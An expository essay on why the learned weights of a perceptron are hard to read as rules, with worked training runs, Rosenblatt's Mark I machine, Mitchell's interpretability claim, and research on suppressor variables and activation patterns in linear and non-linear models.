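# Why the weights of a trained perceptron do not read as rules

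## What a perceptron stores and what counts as a readable rule

A perceptron is a small computing unit that gives yes-or-no answers. It multiplies each input by a number, adds up the products and compares the total with a fixed level. It outputs 1 if the total is higher and 0 otherwise. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s as a model of how a brain might store what it learns. Today's neural networks consist of many units that descend from it.

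A training procedure sets the numbers in a perceptron by working through examples with known answers, so nobody has to choose them by hand. This is the perceptron's main attraction, but it also makes the numbers hard to read. A programmer who writes a rule can normally explain what it is for, whereas training produces numbers that work without anyone deciding what each should stand for. How much of a rule a reader can recover from them depends partly on the inputs and partly on what the reader counts as a rule.

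### The formula and the learning rule

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the inputs. Each one is a feature, which means a measured property of whatever the perceptron is judging: the brightness of a pixel, say, or the answer to a yes/no question coded as 1 or 0. Each input has its own weight, the learned number that multiplies it, and the perceptron has one further learned number, the bias b. The output is

1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b > 0, and 0 otherwise.

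The sum of products is usually written w·x, so the condition becomes w·x + b > 0. Many accounts use a threshold instead of a bias, and the unit outputs 1 when w·x exceeds it. The threshold is the bias with its sign reversed, so a bias of −1 is equivalent to a threshold of 1.

Training goes through the examples one at a time. The perceptron computes its output for an example, and the procedure compares that output with the target, the correct answer. If they agree, nothing changes. If they differ, the procedure adds (target − output)·x to the weights and (target − output) to the bias. Target and output are each 0 or 1, so the difference after a mistake is +1 or −1. When the perceptron wrongly outputs 0, the procedure raises the weight of every input that was 1, and when it wrongly outputs 1, the procedure lowers those weights. Inputs that were 0 keep their weights because they contributed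 nothing to the sum. The teaching page *Perceptron Learning Algorithm* gives the same rule with a step size between 0 and 1, which makes each correction smaller. A step size of 1 keeps the arithmetic in whole numbers.

### One training run in full

Suppose the target is "at least two of three yes/no inputs are 1". There are eight possible inputs, and the procedure presents them in the order 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111, over and over. All three weights and the bias start at zero. The first three inputs cause no trouble: every sum is 0, which does not exceed 0, so the output is 0, as it should be. The first mistake comes at 011. These are all the corrections in the run:

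| Correction | Pass | Input | Sum | Output | Target | New weights | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (−1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 2) | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 2) | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 001 | 2 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 1) | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 2) | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 001 | 2 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) | −1 |

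After the seventh correction, the perceptron classifies all eight input combinations correctly, and further passes change nothing. With weights (1, 1, 1) and bias −1, the sum is the number of inputs that are on, minus one. The sum exceeds 0 exactly when two or three inputs are on.

Each correction adds or subtracts a whole example, so the final numbers are tallies of past mistakes. The second weight is 1 because one correction raised it and none lowered it. The first weight is also 1, but two corrections raised it and one lowered it. The third was raised three times and lowered twice, and the bias was raised three times and lowered four times. The three weights are equal but have different histories, which nobody could recover from the final values. The intermediate values don't match the rule either. After the third correction the weights were (0, 1, 2), which gives the third input twice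 the weight of the second and ignores the first, although the target treats all three alike.

To read a rule from the trained weights and threshold, one must also know what the unit does when the sum equals the threshold. In the formula above, it outputs 0. Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) uses the opposite convention, in which a unit fires when the sum is equal to or greater than the threshold. With weights of (1, 1, 1) and a threshold of 1, the formula above gives the rule "at least two of three", while Rosenblatt's convention gives "at least one of three".

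Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a short proof that the procedure always stops after finitely many corrections, from any starting weights, provided that some set of weights gets every example right. If the bias is treated as a fourth weight on an input that is always 1, the perceptron's state is a vector of four numbers, and the proof tracks its length. For the two-of-three target, one vector that works is (2, 2, 2, −3). Every correction moves the current vector at least a fixed amount further in the direction of the working one, so after n corrections its length must have grown at least in proportion to n. But corrections happen only when the current sum is on the wrong side of zero or exactly zero, so each one adds only a limited amount to the square of the length, and the length can grow no faster than the square root of n. Both bounds can hold only up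 to some finite n. Starting from zero, with these eight examples, they give n²/21 ≤ 4n, so the run, which took seven corrections, could not have taken more than 84.

The theorem guarantees that training reaches some satisfactory set of weights, but it does not specify which one, and nothing in the learning rule steers training toward weights that are easy to read. The values (1, 1, 1) and −1 look tidy partly because training started from zero, moved in whole-number steps and used a target that depends on every input in the same way.

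### The same rule as a program

A symbolic program is one whose steps are explicit rules over named things, written or checked by people. Let the three inputs be the verdicts of three referees on a paper that someone has submitted to a journal. A programmer might write:

```
approvals = 0
if first_referee_approves:   approvals = approvals + 1
if second_referee_approves:  approvals = approvals + 1
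if third_referee_approves:   approvals = approvals + 1
if approvals >= 2:           accept the paper
```

The program's arithmetic is almost line for line what the trained perceptron does, which is to add 1 for every input that is on and compare the total with a fixed number. An editor can explain the 2 in the program's last line by citing the journal's policy of requiring two approvals, but the perceptron's −1 is the net result of three increases and four decreases. The program also includes labels. To translate the perceptron into the program, a reader has to know which input is which referee and how the unit treats ties, and then notice that the weights are equal. After that, the translation takes a moment, and an editor who wanted unanimity could change the bias from −1 to −2 as easily as a programmer could change the 2 to a 3.

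So at least one trained perceptron does read as a rule. The example suggests that a readable rule is a short condition, in terms a person already understands, for when the output is 1. Without the requirements of brevity and familiar terms, every perceptron would qualify, since its output is 1 exactly when w·x + b exceeds 0. Written out, that condition can be a page of decimals multiplied by pixel brightnesses, which is precise but not readable.

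### Mitchell's claim and the questions inside it

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses this problem in the opening chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), which Macmillan has excerpted as *The Roots of Artificial Intelligence*. She contrasts the perceptron with the General Problem Solver, an early puzzle-solving program whose instructions use names such as LEFT-BANK and MOVE. Unlike those symbols, she writes, "a perceptron's weights and threshold don't stand for particular concepts". She says that translating these numbers into rules people can understand is "not easy", and that it gets much harder in modern networks with millions of weights. A stronger version of her claim is that the learned numbers have no meaning of their own, while the rules of a symbolic program do.

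Her running example is a perceptron that detects handwritten 8s in images of 18 by 18 pixels. It has 324 inputs, each the brightness of one pixel from 0 for white to 1 for black, and a weight for each input. Training starts from random values between −1 and 1; she imagines 0.2 for the first weight, −0.6 for the second and 0.7 for the threshold. A person asked to describe an 8 would probably mention two closed loops, one on top of the other, but each of the perceptron's inputs describes only a single pixel. Finding out what the perceptron does by trying every case, as one can with three referees, would require testing about 3 × 10⁹⁷ images even if every pixel were pure black or pure white.

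Mitchell reports no experiment in support of the claim. She argues that because the perceptron's knowledge consists of numbers, it is hard to uncover the rules it is using. This does not follow in general, since the two-of-three perceptron also stores only numbers and its rule is easy to read. The 8 detector differs in having many more inputs, weights with no clear pattern, and inputs that are single pixels, which are far from anything a person would mention in a rule. Storing knowledge as numbers may still be part of the difficulty, but it cannot be all of it.

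She also offers what she calls a rough analogy with the brain. Someone who watched a subset of a person's neurons firing would probably learn nothing about that person's reasons for a decision, whereas the person could explain them in words, if imperfectly. The analogy illustrates the gap between mechanism and explanation, but it doesn't fit the weights well. Firing neurons correspond to a perceptron's momentary activity, while weights correspond to the strengths of connections. The weights stay fixed between decisions, and anyone with access to the machine can copy them all. That person would have complete information but would still have to work out what it means.

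The strong form of the claim runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

1. Does each number mean something alone?
2. Can someone restate the whole set of numbers as a short rule?
3. Does the perceptron's behaviour fix the numbers?

Mitchell's remark about concepts concerns individual weights, while her remark about translation concerns the whole set. She does not discuss in this passage whether a perceptron's behaviour determines its weights, but the question bears on both remarks. If quite different sets of weights produce the same decisions, the exact value of any one weight may be an accident of training.

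The two-of-three perceptron can be read as a rule even though its individual weights cannot. Its first weight is 1, which could equally appear in a unit for "at least one of three" (bias 0) or "all three" (bias −2), so that weight alone does not identify the rule. The three weights and the bias together do translate into a short rule. The perceptron's behaviour does not determine these numbers, because weights of (2, 2, 2) with a bias of −3 give the same eight answers. In this case it would be wrong to infer from the uninformative single weight that the whole perceptron is unreadable, or from the successful translation that each weight has its own meaning.

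In the referee example, a weight has a thin kind of meaning, because it belongs to a named input and sets how much that input adds to the sum. This is a fact about the arithmetic, and it falls well short of a concept like "loop" or "trusted referee". A defender of Mitchell can accept this thin meaning, since Mitchell's complaint is about concepts. Someone who holds the stronger version has to deny that the weight has even this meaning or explain why it does not count.

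### Rosenblatt's Mark I

The adjustable weights in the Mark I Perceptron, the machine that Rosenblatt's group built, did not belong to places on a grid as the weights of the 8 detector do. Rosenblatt used "perceptron" for the whole apparatus, though later writers often reserve the word for a single unit. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes three layers of parts. A camera threw an image onto a 20-by-20 grid of photocells. Wires connected these 400 photocells to 512 association units. Each association unit switched on when the active wires that excited it outnumbered the active wires that inhibited it by a set margin. Eight response units gave the answers.

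The machine learned by adjusting the connections between its association units and its response units. Every association unit had a potentiometer, a variable resistor that set its output voltage between −11 and +11 volts, and a small electric motor that turned the potentiometer during training. When an association unit was on, it sent its voltage to a response unit, which added up the voltages it received and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. Each response unit is a perceptron. In the formula, x₁ is 1 if the first association unit is on and 0 if it is off, and w₁ is that unit's voltage. Hay and colleagues describe the positions of the 512 potentiometers as the machine's memory.

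The training technique they recommend as generally better is a manual version of the rule in the worked example. The operator showed the machine a pattern, noted which response units were wrong and flipped a switch for each. Current then flowed back to the motors of the active association units and changed their voltages, while inactive units stayed the same. Every few seconds the operator checked whether the answer was now correct.

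The weights are hard to read because of the wiring in front of them. A program on an IBM 704 computer drew up the connections from photocells to association units pseudo-randomly, to eliminate what Hay and colleagues called "any particular intentional bias". With all 512 association units in use, each could have up to 15 exciting and 15 inhibiting connections, scattered over the image. The printout gave every association unit its own page, so the condition under which each one switched on was on record. A typical condition would be something like "more of these fifteen points are lit than of those fifteen". This is explicit, and remarkably well documented for a machine of 1960, but no language has a word for such a condition, so a weight on it is hard to put into words too.

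The perceptron's wiring instructions show that no single connection mattered much. If earlier mistakes had filled a photocell's sockets, the people doing the wiring were to plug the wire into a neighbouring socket and carry on, because such errors should be random and would not bias the machine. In the referee program, by contrast, typing the second referee's name in place of the first would count one person twice and leave another out. The machine also came with a voltmeter for reading stored values, which had two settings, and both measured groups of units. One gave the average voltage of all the association units attached to a response unit, and the other gave a figure proportional to the total for the active ones.

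Rosenblatt intended the perceptron to work this way. His 1958 paper began by distinguishing two views of memory. On the first, the brain stores coded images of what it has sensed, so someone who knew the code could in principle reconstruct the original scene, much as one develops a photographic negative. On the second, which Rosenblatt adopted, the brain stores only new or altered connections and retains a preference for one response over another, so no code would let anyone work back from the memory to the stimulus. Rosenblatt ruled out recovering the pictures that had trained the system, whereas Mitchell doubts that one can easily recover the rule it now follows. It can be possible to recover the rule but not the training examples. In the two-of-three example, the weights translate into a rule but do not reveal which examples caused the corrections.

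Rosenblatt also described the memory as distributed. Any one learned association could draw on a large proportion of the association units, and removing some of them would not noticeably damage any particular discrimination, though it would begin to cause a slight decline in all of them. Single weights are therefore hard to interpret, since someone who studies only a few units has little chance of finding out what they contribute.

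Rosenblatt still thought his machines could be understood. He chose probability theory over symbolic logic because he wanted to analyse systems whose general organisation was known but whose exact wiring was not, and he claimed that six measurable quantities were enough to predict how such a system learns, discriminates and generalises. These were the numbers of exciting and of inhibiting connections per association unit, the association units' expected threshold, the proportion of response units to which each association unit was connected, and the numbers of association units and of response units. None of these is an individual learned weight. According to Rosenblatt, simulations on the IBM 704 had confirmed the theory's main predictions for one family of these systems, with the details to be reported separately. Such predictions cover how often a machine of a given design will answer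 correctly after a given amount of training, but not the condition that a particular trained machine applies to the next picture.

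## What a single weight does and does not tell a reader

A perceptron's weight is the amount the weighted sum changes when its input rises by 1 and the other inputs stay the same. If the weight on x₁ is 0.7, raising x₁ by 1 adds 0.7 to the sum, whatever the other inputs are. However, the output changes only when the sum crosses 0. In the two-of-three perceptron, the first referee's approval always adds 1 to the sum, but it changes the verdict only when exactly one of the other two referees approves.

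A weight describes the relation between one input and the answer when all other inputs stay the same, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, from the documentation of the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, contrasts this conditional relation with the marginal relation shown by a trend line in a plot of that input against the answer. In the plot, the other inputs vary as they do in the data.

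An input's weight can even have the opposite sign from its overall relationship with the output. Suppose a perceptron outputs 1 for houses likely to sell above a certain price, and its inputs include floor area and number of rooms. Houses with more rooms tend to be larger, so a plot of price against rooms would slope upward. The weight on rooms could still be negative, because among houses of equal area, more rooms mean smaller rooms. Both can be correct, since the weight applies with the other inputs held fixed, while the slope of the plot lets them vary. Most of the trouble with reading weights comes from mistaking the first, conditional relationship for the second, marginal one.

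### Units and coding

The size of "one unit" depends on the input's scale. If the pixel brightnesses in Mitchell's 8 detector ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, as they do in many image files, a weight of about 0.0008 would have the same effect as her 0.2. So a reader can't rank inputs by the size of their weights unless the inputs share a scale. A common fix is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its input, which gives the change in the sum for a typical variation in that input. The result depends on the data set as well as on the perceptron.

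Yes/no inputs have no physical units, but someone still has to decide which numbers represent the answers. These three perceptrons give the same verdict on every paper:

| How the inputs are coded | Weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 = approves, 0 = rejects | (1, 1, 1) | −1 |
| +1 = approves, −1 = rejects | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | +1/2 |
| First referee: 1 = rejects, 0 = approves; others: 1 = approves, 0 = rejects | (−1, 1, 1) | 0 |

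Replacing each 0/1 input x with (z + 1)/2 gives a new input z that is −1 or +1. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1 becomes ½z₁ + ½z₂ + ½z₃ + 3/2 − 1, and the last two terms make a bias of +1/2. The weights halve because the step from rejection to approval is now two units long. The bias changes sign, so a reader who took −1 to mean that the perceptron leans toward rejection would have to take +1/2 to mean that it leans toward acceptance. The bias is the sum when every input is 0, which means that nobody approves in the original coding but cannot happen in the new one, where each referee's input is −1 or +1.

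Recoding one referee's answer also reverses the sign of that referee's weight, as the table's last row shows. The two-of-three perceptron had the same weights (−1, 1, 1) and bias 0 after its second correction in training. They classify only four of the eight input combinations correctly under the original coding, but all eight when the first referee's answer is recoded.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

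Even when the units and the coding are fixed, a large weight is not a sign that its input carries information about the answer. Researchers have argued about this most in brain imaging. They train classifiers on recordings of brain activity, for instance to tell whether a person is imagining a movement of the left hand or the right. They then often draw the weights as a map and take large values to mark the places where the relevant activity occurs. These classifiers compute a weighted sum as a perceptron does, though they get their weights from procedures other than Rosenblatt's. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues used very small examples to show why such maps can mislead.

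In their simplest case, one sensor picks up the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = signal + heartbeat
x₂ = heartbeat

The best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ leaves only the signal. If the signal is 1 and the heartbeat is 5, the sensors read 6 and 5, and the weighted sum is 1. If the heartbeat drops to −3, they read −2 and −3, and the sum is still 1. The two weights are equal in size, even though x₂ contains none of the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the answer by itself, but it receives a weight because it cancels noise in another input. Haufe and colleagues point out that a reader can infer from two nonzero weights only that at least one of the sensors picks up the signal.

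A reader can also make the opposite mistake of taking a zero weight to mean that an input carries no signal. Suppose x₁ is the signal itself and x₂ is the signal plus some noise. The best weights are (1, 0), even though x₂ contains the signal. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses a map of such weights to decide where to cut, and so cuts in the wrong areas and misses the right ones.

Their other two-input example shows that the uninformative input can get the larger weight. There are two classes of recording. The average of x₁ is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the average of x₂ is 0 in both. Within each class the two inputs vary around these averages with the covariance matrix

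```
Σ = |  1.02  −0.30 |
    | −0.30   0.15 |
```

The diagonal entries are the variances of x₁ and x₂. The −0.30 is their covariance, which is negative because x₂ tends to go down when noise pushes x₁ up. For normally distributed data like this, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class averages, which is (3, 0). That gives (7.14, 14.29), or (1, 2) after rescaling, so x₂ has twice the weight of x₁ even though x₁ has all the information about the class and x₂ has none.

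The weight on x₂ is 2 because the best guess for the noise in x₁, given a value of x₂, is −0.30/0.15 = −2 times that value. Adding 2x₂ therefore removes the predictable part of the noise. Haufe and colleagues report how strongly each quantity correlates with the class label: 0.83 for x₁ alone, 0.04 for x₂ alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum. (The correlation for x₂ is zero by design, and the 0.04 is due to the finite sample.) With these distributions, a classifier that used x₁ alone would get about 7 cases in 100 wrong, and one with weights (1, 2) about 1 in 100.

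The doubled weight depends partly on the units of measurement. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the general case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. If the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the suppressor's weight is −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative input. They warn that picking out the largest weights does not reliably exclude suppressors, since a suppressor's weight can be more than twice the other. But s₁/s₂ changes with the units. Once both inputs have the same amount of noise, the ratio of the weights is −c, which cannot exceed 1 in size. In the example above, multiplying each weight by its input's overall standard deviation gives about 1.81 for x₁ and 0.77 for x₂. Rescaling therefore restores the order in this two-input case, but it can't bring the suppressor's weight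 to zero, because that weight comes from the correlation.

### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues also offer a remedy for linear classifiers. A classifier estimates the answer from the measurements. To find out where the signal is, they reverse this and calculate how strongly each measurement reflects the estimate.

Write ŝ for the weighted sum w·x. Suppose that each input is a multiple of ŝ plus a remainder that does not correlate with ŝ:

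xⱼ = aⱼŝ + εⱼ

Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes the remainder and leaves Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) = aⱼ·Var(ŝ). Since ŝ is itself a weighted sum of the inputs, its covariances with all of them are the entries of Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data with both classes pooled. So

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ).

The numbers aⱼ make up what Haufe and colleagues call the activation pattern. In the example with weights (1, 2), pooling the classes adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x₁, which becomes 3.27, and leaves the other entries of the matrix as they were. The products are

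- for x₁: 3.27 × 1 + (−0.30) × 2 = 2.67
- for x₂: (−0.30) × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The variance of ŝ is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0). It correctly places the signal in x₁ and none in x₂.

The pattern (1, 0) would be wrong as a description of the classifier. Using these numbers as the perceptron's weights would give the version that ignores x₂ and makes seven times as many errors. The pattern shows where the signal is present, but not how the classifier separates it from the noise. For some common training methods, the pattern hardly depends on the classifier. Haufe and colleagues prove that when ordinary least squares sets the weights, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each input with the correct answer, which anyone could compute from the data without training a classifier.

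A larger simulation compared the two kinds of map on 100 data sets, each with 64 channels in an eight-by-eight grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. The patterns correlated with the true layout of the signal at 0.96 to 0.99. The weights correlated with it at 0.44 with no constraint on their size, 0.76 with a penalty on large weights, and 0.65 with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. All the weight maps had large values in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Having fewer nonzero weights did not solve the problem, because a classifier may need a suppressor to do well, and the suppressor's weight then stays nonzero despite the penalty.

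In real recordings the true sources are unknown, but physics provides a partial check. Haufe and colleagues took five minutes of scalp recordings from a person sitting in a parked car with eyes closed and extracted five components of the brain's resting rhythm. If a component comes from one spot in the brain, its map should look like the field of a single electrical source. The activation patterns correlated with such a field at 0.96 to 0.98, and the weights at 0.27 to 0.56. These components came from a method for finding rhythms, not a trained classifier, but the formula for turning weights into patterns is the same.

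Removing the correlations between inputs before training, so that there is no shared noise left to cancel, does not always remove the suppressor's influence. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tested several ways of doing this on the two-input problem and found that only partial regression removes that influence from the best classifier. Sphering, the standard procedure, leaves the suppressor with a nonzero weight because it replaces the original inputs with mixtures of them. The new second input contains some of x₁, and with it some of the signal.

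### Whether linear models are easy to interpret

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023), several of the same researchers draw a broader conclusion from these examples. They write that they "refute the widely accepted notion" that linear models are easy to interpret. They illustrate the danger of that notion with a disease that is equally common in men and women and a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes.

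Suppose the marker is 10 in healthy men and 14 in healthy women, and the disease raises it by 3 in both. A healthy woman then has a higher reading than a sick man, so no threshold on the marker alone can separate the sick from the healthy. A perceptron with weight 1 on the marker, weight −4 on an input that is 1 for women, and bias −11.5 diagnoses everyone correctly. A doctor who saw the −4 might conclude that women are less likely to have the disease, which is false.

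The perceptron subtracts 4 for women, so the −4 correctly describes its computation, and anyone who wants to predict its output for the next patient needs that number. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) supports this reading mathematically. It starts from general requirements on any method that credits a model's output to its inputs, and for a linear model it recovers the learned coefficient as one such credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right way to assign credit depends on the purpose. Applicants who want to know why a model made its prediction about them need an explanation of the model, while biologists who use a model to discover which genes matter need an explanation of the data. For the biologists, a method that accounts for correlations between inputs can find more of the relevant genes.

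The critics accept much of this. Wilming, Budding and colleagues define the inputs that influence a linear model's decision as those with nonzero weights, and they count the suppressor among them. They object to the further step of concluding that an input has something to do with the disease because the model's decision depends on it.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) extends the objection to saying that a model "uses" an input. Its example is a variant of the heartbeat case, x₁ = answer − x₂, where the best weights are (1, 1) and the output equals the answer exactly. The output is statistically independent of x₂, so it is odd to say that the model bases its decision on x₂. The paper applies the point to hiring, where a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex may mean that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's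 effect from another input. A reader cannot tell which from the weights alone. If x₁ and x₂ were unrelated measurements, the same weights would add up two separate pieces of evidence.

In the heartbeat example, when the heartbeat strengthens by 1, both sensor readings rise by 1 and the sum does not change. The weight on x₂ describes the effect of raising x₂ while x₁ stays fixed, which a heartbeat alone never does. But if the cable to the second sensor comes loose, x₂ drops to 0 and the full heartbeat enters the sum. An engineer could predict this failure from the weight of −1, but might conclude from the activation pattern, which has a 0 for x₂, that the sensor is dispensable.

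The negative weight correctly describes the data when the first sensor's reading is held fixed. Among all the moments when that sensor reads 6, a stronger heartbeat means a weaker signal. The suppressor is informative about the answer only in combination with x₁. The examples therefore refute the habit of reading a linear model's weights as a list of what matters in the world, but they do not show that the model is hard to understand. "Subtract 4 from the marker if the patient is a woman, and diagnose the disease if the result exceeds 11.5" is a readable rule, and a doctor who knew that normal levels differ between women and men would immediately see why the 4 is subtracted. The perceptron does not store that knowledge, so a doctor without it would have the exact rule but would not know the reason for it.

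### How often uninformative inputs get large weights

Small examples prove that weights can mislead a reader, but not how often they do. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the published cases of misleading weights all had weak signals. They took recordings from electrodes implanted in the brain of one epilepsy patient at rest, kept the 38 channels with clean data, and divided the recording into trials of two fictitious conditions, A and B. They then added an artificial signal to some channels in the A trials, varying its strength from 1 to 8 times the noise level and the number of channels from 2 to 38. This gave them real noise, with its natural correlations, and a signal whose location they knew.

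Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda trained two kinds of linear classifier on data in which some channels had added signal, then ranked the channels by the size of their weights. Channels without added signal sometimes ranked too high. These false positives occurred only when the signal was weak, and in most cases they were unlikely to reach the top ten. Testing each channel separately, which researchers often treat as the standard of truth, also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong. They conclude that weights can in some cases stand in for the underlying signal.

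This is good evidence against discarding every weight map, but it covers a limited range. The recordings came from one person, and Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda note that they did not vary the correlations between channels, which create suppressors. The results were best for strong signals spread over many channels, where few uninformative channels are left to be ranked by mistake. But they say real recordings of this type often have signal in only a few channels. They also concede that it is not straightforward to tell which of their simulated situations a real data set resembles, so a researcher can't easily know whether a new weight map is trustworthy.

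Some brain-imaging researchers now routinely transform the weights. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* used the transformation to study which brain connections predict test scores, and described the direct reading of weights in most earlier studies as potentially "highly misleading". It illustrates this with a version of the heartbeat case in which the noise is head motion in the scanner. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives nearly the same example as its reason for transforming the weights.

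### Suppressors in non-linear models

A classifier that is not a single weighted sum has no one set of weights to transform. The importance of an input can differ from case to case, so explanation methods usually approximate the classifier near one case with a linear model and report that model's weights. These local weights have the same suppressor problem. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the activation pattern to these local models with a method called PatternLocal. It computes the local model's output for training examples similar to the case being explained, then measures how strongly each input varies with that output.

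A demonstration of PatternLocal uses two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the task is to tell whether the two signals have the same sign. A perfect classifier checks whether (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) is positive. Near any given case, the local weights are proportional to s₂ for x₁, s₁ for x₂ and s₁ − s₂ for x₃. The weight on x₃ is almost never zero, although x₃ contains only the disturbance. The covariance of x₃ with the local weighted sum, however, is zero. The disturbance enters x₁ and x₃ with a plus sign and x₂ with a minus sign, so the covariance is the variance of d times [s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂)], which is 0. This calculation assumes that the inputs vary together near the chosen case as they do in the data as a whole. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, PatternLocal gave x₃ almost zero importance, while three standard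 methods gave it a substantial share.

Gjølbye and colleagues then tested PatternLocal on neural networks that classify artificial images of simple block shapes hidden in noise, where the pixels that matter are known. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes could move and rotate. But with moving shapes and spatially correlated noise, two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. On brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack sharp edges, the filters failed in the examples shown, and PatternLocal's maps followed the lesions more closely than those of LIME, a popular method based on local weights.

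An edge filter uses only the image, so its good scores cannot reflect how the network decides. A map scores well on the benchmark if it marks the pixels that carry the signal, which is also what the activation pattern shows for a linear classifier. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method against the known correct maps, which nobody has for a real problem. PatternLocal needs training data similar to the case it explains, with images that line up with one another, as medical scans usually do and holiday photographs do not. Even then, Gjølbye and colleagues advise treating its maps as suggestive, not definitive.

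## Why different weights can produce the same decisions

In the training run of the first section, the perceptron ended with equal weights for three referees whom the rule treats alike. The match depended on the order of the examples. If the procedure starts from zero again but presents the eight inputs backwards, from 111 down to 000, it makes ten corrections and stops at weights (1, 2, 2) and bias −2:

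| Correction | Pass | Input | Sum | Target | New weights | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 111 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 0 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 010 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 111 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 2) | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 2) | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | 001 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 1) | −2 |
| 7 | 3 | 111 | 0 | 1 | (1, 2, 2) | −1 |
| 8 | 3 | 010 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1, 2) | −2 |
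| 9 | 4 | 110 | 0 | 1 | (2, 2, 2) | −1 |
| 10 | 4 | 100 | 1 | 0 | (1, 2, 2) | −2 |

The new perceptron accepts a paper when x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ exceeds 2. Any two approvals add up to at least 3, and one alone gives at most 2, so all eight decisions are the same as before. But the first referee now has half the weight of each of the others. Someone who found these weights in a journal's software might well conclude that the editor trusts the first referee less.

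### Weights as a tally of mistakes

Since each correction adds or subtracts a whole example, the final weights are the starting weights plus a signed tally of the mistakes made on the way:

| Example | Target | Tally, first run | Tally, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 100 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 011 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | +2 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
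| 111 | 1 | 0 | +3 |

Each weight is the sum of the entries in the rows where its input is 1. For the first referee, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1 in the first run and 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 in the second. The bias is the sum of the whole column.

In the second run, the first referee's weight is low because 100 is the first of the three single-approval inputs in every pass. The perceptron often processes it just after a correction has raised the bias, and gets it wrong. Correcting that mistake also lowers the bias, so 010 and 001 need fewer corrections. As a result, mistakes on single approvals lower the first weight three times, the second twice and the third once. Learning stops at the first set of weights that classifies every input correctly, so these differences remain.

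The tally can even replace the weights, so that the perceptron judges a new paper by comparing it with past examples. For each example in the tally, it counts the approvals the example shares with the new paper, adds 1 and multiplies by the example's tally. It then sums the results. For the input 110 and the first run's tally, this gives −1 − 2 − 2 + 2 + 4 = 1, the same as the weights give. The kernel perceptron, a variant from 1964, stores its knowledge in this form. A reader can't reconstruct the tally from the weights, because different mistakes can change the weights in the same way. For example, a mistake on 110 followed by one on 100 raises the second weight by 1 and changes nothing else, and a mistake on 011 followed by one on 001 does the same.

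The final weights also depend on the starting weights. A perceptron that started with weights (5, 3, 4) and bias −6 would already classify all eight inputs correctly, so training would never change it, and its numbers would contain nothing learned from the examples. Mitchell's 8 detector starts with random weights, so each final weight depends partly on its random starting value.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

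The limit of 84 corrections in the first section is one case of a general formula, which again counts the bias as a weight. Let R be the length of the longest example, let u be a vector of length 1 that classifies every example correctly, and let γ (gamma) be the smallest absolute value of u·x over all examples x. If the weights start at zero, the procedure makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes. In Novikoff's proof, each correction moves the weights by at least γ in the direction of u and adds at most R² to their squared length.

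For the referees, R is 2 and the best u points along (2, 2, 2, −3), so γ is 1/√21. The formula does not depend on the order of the examples, so the same limit applies to both runs.

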